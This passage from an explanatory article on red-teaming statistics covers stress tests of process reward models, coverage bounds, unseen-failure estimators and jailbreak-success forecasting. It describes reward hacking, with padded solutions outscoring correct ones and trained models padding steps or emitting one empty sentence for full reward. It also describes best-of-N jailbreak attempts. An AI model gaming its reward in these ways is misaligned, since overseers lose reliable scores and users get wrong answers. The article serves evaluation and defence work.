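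The rule would still need a limit on repeated selection. If H's next twenty children all landed in niche 2 and scored 0.5, H would stay at 1.00 and the program would keep choosing it. An exploration bonus like GPTFuzzer's would eventually lead the program to choose other prompts. Dividing by all the prompts in a niche, not just the ancestor's own descendants, would also reduce the credit for failures another lineage had already found.

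The choice of parent also depends on how the program forms the niches. If chain grouping linked niches 2 and 3 through a few prompts between them, H's three descendants would share one niche. H's credit would fall to 1.5 / 3, or 0.50, and the program would go back to choosing G as the parent.

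## Process reward model stress tests: what a filled archive proves

A developer who has repaired the failures in an archive will want to know how bad the remaining failures can be. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, worked out which kinds of coverage can answer that question. They tested their ideas on models that grade mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the final answer, so their failure counts don't depend on another model's grading.

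### Edits that make a right answer wrong and raise its score

A process reward model reads a step-by-step solution and scores each step, usually from 0 to 1. A program then combines the step scores into one score for the solution, for instance by taking the average or the lowest. Developers use these models to choose the best of several solutions, guide a search for the next step and supply rewards in reinforcement learning, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also uses one to find the step that a model should redo. All of these uses become less reliable if wrong solutions can outscore right ones.

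Shihab and Afrin start with a correct solution and edit it so that the final answer is wrong. The severity of the edit is the rise in the reward model's score, or 0 if the score doesn't rise. If the correct solution scores 0.70 and the wrong version 0.85, the severity is 0.15. Their grid has 25 cells, one for each combination of five kinds of edit, such as adding redundant checks or repeating the wrong answer, and five sizes of edit. MAP-Elites keeps the most severe edit it finds in each cell.

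### Three kinds of coverage

Shihab and Afrin distinguish certified coverage from visited coverage and failure coverage. Certified coverage is the share of cells for which someone has proved that no possible attack on the repaired model exceeds a stated severity, ε. Suppose a search tries edits in 90 of 100 cells and finds failures in 40, and the developer then repairs the model and proves this limit for 30. Visited coverage is 90%, failure coverage is 40% and certified coverage is 30%. The figures that Munshi and colleagues reported for chat models measure visited and failure coverage.

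A cell's severity is the severity of the worst possible attack in it, which the search may not have found. Training the model on a failure from that cell therefore doesn't prove the cell is safe, and neither does a new search that finds nothing there.

### What certified coverage bounds

Let ρ be the certified coverage and W the highest severity in any uncertified cell after the repair. Shihab and Afrin prove that

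average severity of the cells ≤ ρ × ε + (1 − ρ) × W

share of cells with a severity above ε ≤ 1 − ρ

Suppose a grid has ten cells, eight of them certified at ε = 0.05, and W is 0.9. Each certified cell has a severity of at most 0.05 and each of the other two at most 0.9, so the average severity is at most 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.22, and at most 20% of the cells exceed 0.05.

W can exceed the worst severity in those cells before the repair, because training a model to resist one kind of attack may make it more vulnerable to another. A developer who doesn't know W can use 1, the highest possible severity, which gives a limit of 0.24 in this example.

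The average counts every cell equally, but attackers may favor some cells over others. If 60% of attacks fall in the two uncertified cells, the limit on the average severity of an attack rises to 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.56. Shihab and Afrin give a weighted version of the formula.

### Why no percentage below 100 bounds the worst cell

Repairing 99% of the cells can leave the worst remaining severity unchanged. Suppose all 100 cells have a severity of 0.9 and the developer repairs 99 of them perfectly. The last cell still has a severity of 0.9. The same can happen at any coverage below 100%, so no formula based on coverage alone can guarantee that the worst case has improved.

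If a developer chose the cells to repair at random, 99% coverage would give a 99% chance of including the worst cell. But the failure in that cell would be just as severe if it were left out. A search also doesn't choose cells at random, since it tends to miss the ones that are hard to reach.

Shihab and Afrin illustrated the problem on an artificial grid of 576 cells. They set the severities themselves, with a few smooth peaks and a maximum of 1, and let MAP-Elites explore. They then treated every cell it visited as repaired and set its severity to 0.017. The last column below shows what the worst remaining severity would be if it fell in proportion to coverage.

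| Tests | Cells repaired | Worst remaining severity | If proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Between 500 and 1,000 tests, the search covered another 27% of the grid without reaching the worst remaining cell. At 96% coverage, about 23 cells were left. The average severity over the whole grid was then at most 0.04, but the worst cell's severity was 0.62. The experiment assumed perfect repairs, so it only illustrates the arithmetic and doesn't show how well training would repair a real model.

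### A bound on the worst attack

To bound the severity of the worst attack, a developer needs to know how different untested attacks can be from tested ones. This requires a distance between any two possible attacks, not just between cells. The bound also requires a limit on how fast severity changes with distance. Severity satisfies a Lipschitz condition with constant L if the severities of any two attacks differ by at most L times the distance between them.

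The covering radius, r, is the largest distance from any possible attack to the nearest tested one. If no tested attack has a severity above ε after the repair, then

severity of the worst possible attack ≤ ε + L × r

This holds because every possible attack lies within a distance r of some tested attack whose severity is at most ε. The two severities can differ by at most L × r, so no possible attack has a severity above ε + L × r.

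Suppose each attack is a point on a line from 0 to 10, with ε = 0.02 and L = 0.1.

| Points tested | Covering radius | Bound on the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 1, 3, 5 and 7 | 3 | 0.32 |
| 100 points from 0 to 1 | 9 | 0.92 |

The last row has by far the most tests but the weakest bound, because all its tests are at one end of the line. If measured severities can be too low by up to some amount, the developer has to add that amount to the bound.

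### Why padding raises an average

In their larger experiment, Shihab and Afrin attacked Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open process reward model, using correct solutions to 107 school mathematics problems. They tried 45 edits per problem with each way of combining the step scores. They found 44 failures when the score was the average over the steps and one when it was the lowest step score.

Most of the difference comes from padding. If a solution has k steps and an edit adds m more, the average changes by

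m / (k + m) × (average of the added steps − average of the existing steps)

Suppose a correct solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8, with an average of 0.85. An edit makes the last step wrong, which lowers its score to 0.4 and the average to 0.75. The edit then adds six harmless checking steps that score 0.95 each. The average rises to 0.87, so the wrong solution now scores higher than the correct one. The lowest step score, however, has dropped from 0.8 to 0.4, and adding steps cannot raise it.

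The padding doesn't have to be persuasive. In a control experiment, Shihab and Afrin changed the final number in every solution and combined this with five plain edits. All 47 failures came from the two edits that added empty filler or restated the question. An earlier study, *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026), added redundant steps without changing the answer, which raised the same Qwen model's score by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases.

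Models also learn to pad during training. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that split simple operations into needless steps when part of their reward was the average step score. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain access-control decisions, using a checker that didn't penalise irrelevant reasons. The model cited more and more reasons. The checker's score reached 0.940, while an exact measure of the explanations' faithfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

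### Failure counts and severity

Shihab and Afrin repeated the search on harder problems from the MATH-500 set, and on a Llama 3.1-based process reward model from the RLHFlow project.

| Model and problems | Failures, average score | Failures, lowest score | Failure coverage, average score | Largest rise, average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, school problems | 44 | 1 | 40% | 0.294 |
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 41 | 19 | 32% | 0.232 |
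| RLHFlow, school problems | 645 | 675 | 100% | 0.005 |

RLHFlow looks far worse than Qwen by failure coverage, but its largest score increase is almost sixty times smaller. If only increases of at least 0.01 counted as failures, RLHFlow's coverage under average scoring would drop to zero, while Qwen would still fail on 15% of the school problems. On MATH-500, using the lowest score still left 19 failures, but the largest increase was only 0.020.

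A search can also find no failures because the software is broken. When Shihab and Afrin tested a third model, Skywork-o1, their program couldn't read its step scores and recorded them all as zero. No edit could raise the recorded scores, so the model appeared to have no failures. They excluded the result.

Using the lowest score removes the incentive to pad but creates an incentive to write very little. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that using the lowest score prevented a shortcut in which a model trained on summed scores wrote only thinking steps and never solved the problem. But in *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on the lowest step score from the same Qwen model, and the small model learned to answer every problem with one empty introductory sentence. This sentence earned the maximum reward of 1.0 because it contained no error, while accuracy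 fell to 0%. Shihab and Afrin's search could not have recorded this failure, because it counts an edit only if the edited solution has a final answer that the program can read.

### Repair and a fresh search

Shihab and Afrin fine-tuned the Qwen model on the failures from the first search and attacked it again from new starting points. The new search found one failure on the school problems, with a rise of 0.0012, and none on MATH-500. In a stricter test, they repaired the model with failures from half of the school problems and searched the other half, and again found only one failure.

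A later experiment compared the same problems before and after repair and gave less favourable results. It used 53 problems to find failures for training and 54 others for the searches. The search found failures on 8 of the 54 problems before the repair, and on 2, 3 and 4 problems after three separate training runs. The repair therefore removed at least half of the failures, but it reduced the largest rise by less than half, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. The repaired models were better at ranking correct solutions above corrupted ones, but their scores became less accurate estimates of whether a solution was correct.

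The archive was no better than simpler methods as a source of training data. Shihab and Afrin also trained the model on failures from random edits, from trying every cell in turn and from a search for only the strongest attacks. Each left failures on 2 of the 54 problems, although they supplied only 13 training examples, compared with 20 from the archive. Training on ordinary solutions alone changed nothing. The improvement therefore came from adversarial training (training on successful attacks), not from the variety of the archive.

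However, the archive had little variety. All 20 of its failures came from the same kind of edit, padding with checks, so the experiment couldn't show whether a varied archive helps when a model has several unrelated weaknesses. The grid was also too small for MAP-Elites to have an advantage as a search method. With the same budget, random variation and trying every cell each found failures in 48% of the cells, compared with 40% for MAP-Elites.

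### Whether free text can meet the conditions

Shihab and Afrin certified no cells on the real models, because a search that finds no failures doesn't prove there are none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that failures often escape testers, especially those with limited access or resources. A clean result can still be strong evidence that common failures are absent, but Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that current test sets are far too small to show that rare failures are absent.

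To illustrate the formula for the worst attack, Shihab and Afrin put measured values into it. They defined the distance between two edits as up to 1 for the difference in size, plus 1 if the edits were of different kinds. They set L to 0.46, the fastest change in severity per unit of distance that they observed. They assumed that the repair would reduce the severity in every tested cell to 0.02. With 5 to 20 cells tested, r was 1 and the formula gave 0.48, which is higher than any severity the search had found. With all 25 tested, r was 0 and the formula gave 0.02.

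Neither figure is a guarantee. An observed rate of change can be too low, because an untested pair of attacks may differ more sharply. The distance also ignores the problem and the exact wording, so any two edits in the same cell are at a distance of 0, and the Lipschitz condition requires them to have the same severity, however large L is. In practice their severity differs, since before the repair the search found failures on only 18 of the 107 problems. The assumed value of 0.02 was also too low for the later repairs, after which new searches found rises about ten times as large.

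A usable distance would have to compare complete texts. One candidate is the Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes it as a principled basis for applying Lipschitz conditions to language models. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) calculated a valid L for small, simple text classifiers. On a set of news articles, they could guarantee a correct classification for 38.8% of the texts after any one-character change and for 13.9% after any two-character change. These changes are much smaller than those in a padding attack, which adds whole sentences.

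The known limits are much weaker for transformers, the architecture that large language models use. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. When they kept L below 10, the model predicted 21% of the test text correctly, compared with 39% for an ordinary model. When they matched the ordinary model's accuracy, the proven limit rose to 10²⁶⁴. The true L is probably much smaller, because the model's internal values stayed far from the worst case, but computing it exactly is hard. These limits also apply to changes in the numbers inside a model, which would still have to be related to a distance between texts.

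The covering radius is no easier to control. Even if we count only ten-word texts from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ of them. If distance is the number of words that differ, each test covers about 100,000 texts within a distance of 1, so a developer would need at least 10³⁵ tests to reach r = 1. Testers of physical systems have a more natural measure of distance, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes similar measures of how well tests fill the space of possible disturbances.

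Another approach is to prove limits over a model's internal representations instead of its input text. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) call defining a meaningful neighbourhood of a text an open problem. They drew boxes around the internal representations of known harmful prompts in three safety classifiers, and calculated whether each classifier would label every point in a box as harmful. All three had points they would not label as harmful. But the method can't turn a point back into text, so it's unclear whether any real prompt could reach those points.

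A developer can get a guarantee for a short, fixed list of attacks. If each of the 25 edits had one exact wording for each of the 107 problems, 2,675 tests would cover every attack on the list. The covering radius would be 0 and L wouldn't matter, provided the model always gives the same text the same score. But the guarantee wouldn't cover reworded attacks.

### Whether a repaired cell stays repaired

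A repair is more likely to hold up against a new search that uses the same methods as the old one. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes attacking a reward model, adding the successful attacks to its training data and retraining it. After two rounds, the same attack procedure no longer worked. Shihab and Afrin also reused the same kinds of edit in their new searches. They tried new wording too, but it caused failures on only 3.7% of problems even before the repair, so that test could show little about whether the repair worked.

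Repairs work less well against an attacker that can change its approach. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for grading open-ended answers. One language model wrote a useless answer designed to score well, and the program then revised the rubric to favour an honest answer. Dai and colleagues classed nearly 99% of the original rubrics as exploitable. The program kept only revisions that weakened the next attack, but the attacker went on finding new loopholes and could still beat some rubrics after two rounds. This result may not carry over to process reward models, because a rubric is easier to exploit than a mathematics problem with one right answer. But in Rainbow Teaming, too, a new search still found many failures in the retrained chat model.

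Repeated repair may also never catch up with new attacks. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers a defender who keeps testing and repairing while the set of possible attacks grows. Even if the defender eventually blocks each attack, there may never be a time when all of them are blocked. For example, if ten new attacks become possible each month and the developer repairs each one a month later, ten attacks always work. A certificate for a cell would therefore need to specify the attacks and model version it covers, and the developer would have to renew it whenever either changed.

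## Software fuzzing: estimating the failures a search has not found

Bounding the worst possible attack requires conditions that free text rarely meets. It is easier to estimate the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind of failure. Software testers need the same estimate when a fuzzer, the kind of tool that inspired GPTFuzzer, has run for days without a crash. *STADS* ("software testing as discovery of species"; Böhme, 2018) takes a method for estimating it from ecology.

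### Kinds of behaviour as species

An ecologist who samples insects in a rainforest sees a few species many times and many species only once. If many species have turned up only once, the sample has probably missed others that are just as rare. Böhme treats each test as an insect and each kind of program behaviour as a species. The discovery probability is the chance that the next test shows a species not yet seen. The Good-Turing estimate, which the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed, is

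estimated discovery probability = f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of tests. To see why this works, imagine removing one test at random from the log. The chance that the removed test showed a kind that appears nowhere else in the log is exactly f₁ / n, and the next test is in nearly the same position as the removed one.

A second formula, called Chao1, estimates how many kinds exist in total:

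total number of kinds ≥ S + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

Here S is the number of kinds seen so far and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If f₂ is zero, f₁(f₁ − 1) / 2 replaces the fraction f₁² / (2f₂). The result is an estimated lower bound, because a sample can't show how many extremely rare kinds there are.

### A log of 2,000 queries

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a red team draws 2,000 prompts independently from one fixed source and sorts the resulting failures by risk category and attack strategy.

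| Result | Kinds | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| No failure | not counted | 1,700 |
| Kinds of failure seen three or more times | 9 | 280 |
| Kinds seen twice | 5 | 10 |
| Kinds seen once | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 24 | 2,000 |

The estimated discovery probability is 10 / 2,000, or 0.5%, so the team should expect to need about 200 more queries to find the next new kind. Chao1 gives 24 + 10² / (2 × 5), or about 34 kinds in total, so at least ten are probably still undiscovered. Böhme also gives a formula for estimating what a longer search would find. With these numbers, another 2,000 queries would reveal about six new kinds and lower the discovery probability to about 0.2%.

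How far to trust the 0.5% depends on how cautious the team wants to be. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, derived a formula for the typical error, which is about 0.2 percentage points for this log. For the least favourable distribution of kinds, the typical error with 2,000 queries would be 1.8 points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee that holds for any distribution with 95% confidence, and here it allows an error of up to 11 points. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (Lee and Böhme, 2024), a genetic algorithm found estimators with about 80% of Good-Turing's mean squared error, which makes the typical error only about a tenth smaller.

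### When no test fails

If all 2,000 queries had been harmless, f₁ would be zero and so would the estimate, although the target might still fail. A different calculation gives an upper limit. If each query has a probability p of causing a failure, the chance of seeing none in n independent queries is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about

p ≤ 3 / n

For 2,000 queries, the bound is 0.15%. At that rate, a model that has a million conversations a day would fail in 1,500 of them. To lower the bound to one in a million, the team would need three million queries without a failure.

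Böhme suggests another way to put an upper limit on the risk when nothing has failed. If the tester also sorts harmless behaviour into kinds, any failure would be a new kind, so the discovery probability is at least as high as the chance of a failure. In one run, AFL tested a library that reads JPEG images for 24 hours. After 124.8 million inputs it had seen 95 paths through the code exactly once and no crashes, which gives a discovery probability of about 8 in 10 million. The zero-failure bound for the same run is about 30 times lower, at 2.4 in 100 million, but it is valid only for independent tests, and AFL chooses its inputs based partly on earlier results.

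### How an evolutionary search breaks the assumptions

All of these formulas assume that each test is an independent draw from a fixed distribution, which can be arbitrarily skewed. Böhme's example is a compiler fuzzer that uses programs with loops more often because they have exposed more bugs in the past. The estimates remain valid as long as this bias stays fixed during the run. An evolutionary search violates the assumption because it changes its distribution in every generation.

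Selection especially distorts the Good-Turing estimate because it repeats failures of kinds that had been seen only once. Suppose the red team runs an evolutionary search on its log, making 20 children from each of the ten prompts that revealed a kind seen once. Each prompt has at least one child that repeats its failure, and none of the 200 children reveals a new kind. Then f₁ is zero, the estimated discovery probability falls from 0.5% to 0, and Chao1 estimates a total of 24 kinds, the number already found. But a fresh prompt from the original source is exactly as likely to reveal a new kind as it was before. Inherited credit makes the distortion worse because it sends even more queries to lineages that have already succeeded.

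Novelty search can cause the opposite error. If a search avoids repetition so well that every query shows a different kind, f₁ / n stays at 100% until the search runs out of new kinds, even when few remain. For this reason, Böhme excludes fuzzers designed to take a new path with every test.

Even without these distortions, the estimate would describe only the prompts that this search tends to generate. If its mutator never produces Welsh, the search cannot find failures that occur only in Welsh, and no formula will count them. Böhme compares this to surveying the world's rainforests without visiting Madagascar, which has many species found nowhere else. Users and attackers write different prompts from those the search generates, so a discovery probability of 0.5% for the search could be far too high for ordinary users and far too low for a skilled attacker.

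### Whether the estimates survive adaptation

Böhme knew that AFL breaks the assumption of a fixed distribution, since it keeps inputs that reach new code and varies them further. To find out how much this matters, he ran AFL on six programs, ten times each, for 100 hours per run. The estimated total number of paths was often far off at first. The estimate came within 10% of the reference value in the first 12 hours for four programs, but took 48 hours for the other two. Böhme concluded that the bias from adaptation fades as a run continues.

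This evidence is weaker than it looks because nobody knew the true number of paths. The reference value was the same estimator's result at 100 hours, so the measured error had to shrink as a run approached that point. Results from longer runs are more informative. On a library that reads XML files, the estimate after 48 hours implied a total of about 9,900 paths, but AFL had found 10,846 on average by 800 hours. On the JPEG library, the estimate fell from about 6,400 after 12 hours to about 5,200 after 24, but AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of a week.

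Forecasts over a few hours were more accurate. From 18 hours onwards, predictions of AFL's total path count up to four hours ahead were within 2% of the actual number. By then the totals were changing so slowly that predicting no change would have been nearly as accurate.

However, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later reported in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the standard estimators substantially and systematically underestimate the true risk when a fuzzer learns from feedback. An engineer who stops once the estimate falls below an acceptable level might need to test for orders of magnitude longer before the true risk is that low. They still recommend the discovery probability as an upper bound on the risk, but they propose new estimators for it that account for the fuzzer's adaptation.

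It is also unclear whether the bias reliably fades. One hypothesis is that it is negligible by the time the number of kinds seen once has fallen to the number seen twice. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, published a plan to test this by running fuzzers with and without feedback, and by using artificial programs whose reachable code is known. They note that the bias might shrink, level off or grow again during a run. Whatever the tests find, a red team has reason to be wary of using this threshold as a stopping rule, because a search that breeds from every rare failure could reach it within a generation or two.

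The Good-Turing estimate can also be too high. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that one test often covers many linked pieces of code. In their example, a single test reaches about a thousand new pieces, and the estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They fix this by counting the tests that reach at least one piece that no other test reaches, instead of counting the pieces. In trials on eight programs, this reduced the median error to a fifth. A red team has the same problem if its judge can give one response several labels, such as fraud, privacy and misinformation.

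AFL's record provides little evidence about evolutionary red teaming, where there is less reason to expect the bias to fade. AFL's pool of inputs stabilizes as discoveries become rare, and the program ends up varying the same inputs repeatedly. A search that selects by a judge's score can keep replacing its prompts as long as scores rise, even if it finds no new kinds of failure. Many red-teaming searches also stop after a few thousand tests, whereas AFL had run more than 60 million on the JPEG library after 12 hours.

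### What counts as one kind

Böhme's fuzzer identifies a path automatically, but a red team has to decide when two failures are the same. The invented log yields very different results under three definitions of "the same failure".

| Definition of a kind | Kinds seen | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next query is new | Estimated total, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk category | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0.05% | 8 |
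| Category and strategy | 24 | 10 | 5 | 0.5% | 34 |
| Exact wording of the prompt | 290 | 280 | 10 | 14% | 4,200 |

Every row uses the same target and the same 2,000 responses. A developer who wanted a reassuring result could choose the first definition after seeing the data, so the team should settle on a definition before testing begins. Automatic grouping doesn't remove the problem, because the number of species in Shelar and Desell's experiments also depended on the grouping method.

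The same effect appears in other uses of machine learning. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) used Good-Turing methods to estimate how much of the input a model receives in use is rare or missing in its data. The study used data from wearable motion sensors, recorded during activities such as walking. Defining a situation by activity alone gave 14 situations, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and also adding the intensity of movement gave 78. The estimated share of poorly covered situations rose with each refinement. Under a still finer definition, about 95% of use fell in situations with fewer than five examples.

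### How the judge's errors enter

False alarms affect these estimates far more than they affect an ordinary success rate. A harmless response misjudged as a failure is likely to look like a new kind of failure, so it adds to f₁. If the judge were wrong on only 0.3% of harmless responses, five of the ten kinds seen once in the log could be false alarms. Removing those five would lower the discovery probability from 0.5% to 0.25%, and the estimated number of missing kinds from ten to between two and three. People should therefore check every failure of a kind seen only once or twice, which in this log means reading 20 responses.

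Missed failures have the opposite effect. If the judge never recognises a certain kind of failure, that kind will be missing from the log and from any estimate based on it. Böhme therefore limits his guarantees to errors that the checking software can detect. A team that knows what share of failures its judge catches can adjust the zero-failure bound by dividing it by that share. The general chat models in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* caught between 6% and 65% of failures. With those models as judges, the bound for 2,000 clean queries would rise from 0.15% to between 0.23% and 2.5%.

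### Forecasts for language models

Published uses of unseen-species estimates in red teaming are hard to find. The closest work with language models, *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025), applies a refined version of Good-Turing to a model's answers to estimate how much knowledge, such as mathematical theorems, the model has but hasn't yet expressed. Researchers who study failures have mostly forecast how often known failures will occur over many more attempts.

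*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SABER, a method that makes 100 attempts at each request in a fixed list of harmful requests and predicts the share that would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Simply treating each request's success rate in the first 100 attempts as its true rate gives wrong predictions for requests that have not yet succeeded. A request with a true success rate of 0.2% has an 82% chance of failing all 100 times. The simple method would then predict that it never succeeds, although it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

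SABER assumes that the requests' success rates follow a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, and fits the curve to all the results together. It then predicts

success at N attempts = 1 − (1 − success at n attempts) × (n / N)^α

where α comes from the fitted curve. If 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1^0.3, or 80%.

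Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 requests with three attack methods, two targets (Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 and GPT-4.1 mini from 2025) and two judges. SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average and about 6 at most, compared with an average of 12.04 for the simple method. They also found that the ranking of attack methods can change with the number of attempts. One method was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

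The choice of judge sometimes mattered more than the choice of formula. For one attack on Llama, the measured success rate at 1,000 attempts was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with the other. SABER can forecast the success rate a given judge will record, but it provides no way to determine which judge is right.

SABER also can't show that a request is safe. Under a Beta distribution, every request has some chance of success, so the predicted rate approaches 100% as the number of attempts grows, even if the target would always refuse some requests. Because the forecast requires independent attempts, it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each response.

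Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address a different problem, in which a model behaves well in a small test but does something dangerous once it has answered billions of queries. They choose a behaviour in advance, such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis, and measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the behaviour. The highest probability in a set of queries rises predictably as the set grows, so they could use a small set to forecast the emergence of such behaviours among up to a thousand times as many queries.

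This comes closer to what a developer needs before release, because it concerns queries that nobody has tested. But it works only for a behaviour named in advance, and only if later queries resemble the earlier ones. Neither method estimates how many kinds of failure remain unknown.

### An audit in two parts

A red team can avoid most of these problems by separating the search for failures from the measurement of how common they are. The evolutionary search can then use ancestor credit, archives or novelty rewards freely, because nobody will calculate a probability from its log. The search produces a list of failures that people have confirmed. The team bases all its probability claims on a separate random sample.

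Before drawing the sample, the team has to write down which distribution it represents. For ordinary use, the prompts could come from a random selection of real conversations, with users' permission. For misuse, they could come from a fixed attacker model with fixed instructions, which writes each prompt without seeing earlier results. The team also decides in advance on the number of queries, the judge and the definition of a kind of failure. Each query should use a new prompt, because ten responses to one prompt provide little information about other prompts.

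With a budget of 10,000 queries, the team might spend 7,000 on the search and 3,000 on the sample. If the sample contained no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for that distribution would be 0.1%. If it contained six, the estimated rate would be 0.2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.07% to 0.44%. Claims about separate risk categories need much larger samples. If the team ran 300 queries in each of ten categories and found no failures, the bound for any one category would be 1%, and the bound that holds for all ten at once with 95% confidence would be 1.8%.

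The search and the sample can also be used to check each other. If the search found 24 kinds of failure and the sample contained three of them, the other 21 are real but probably rare in the distribution sampled. If the sample contains a kind of failure that the search missed, the search's designers can look for the cause. After a repair, the team needs a new sample.

The team can also draw the sample from prompts close to the search's best ones. To do this, it stops the search and freezes the population, then repeatedly picks a parent at random, has the mutator rewrite it once and tests the result without adding it to the population. The distribution no longer changes, so the Good-Turing estimate is valid again. Böhme makes the same point about fuzzers that vary a fixed set of inputs and ignore feedback. The estimate applies only to prompts one rewrite away from the frozen population, but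 the search would have tried those next.

None of these samples represents an attacker who adapts. To account for one, the team could treat an entire search as a single test. Queries within a search depend on each other, but separate searches are independent if each starts from its own random seeds and shares nothing with the rest. If 20 searches find no failure in a certain category, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such search would find one is 14%. The team can estimate the chance of finding a new kind of failure with Lee and Böhme's method, which counts the tests that contain something seen in no other test. If six of the 20 searches each found at least one kind that no other search found, the next search has roughly a 30% chance of finding another new kind.

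Twenty searches require twenty times the resources of one, and the 14% bound is still loose. The bound also applies only to attackers who use the same program with the same budget. But it fully accounts for how the search learns from its results, which no estimate based on a single run's queries does.
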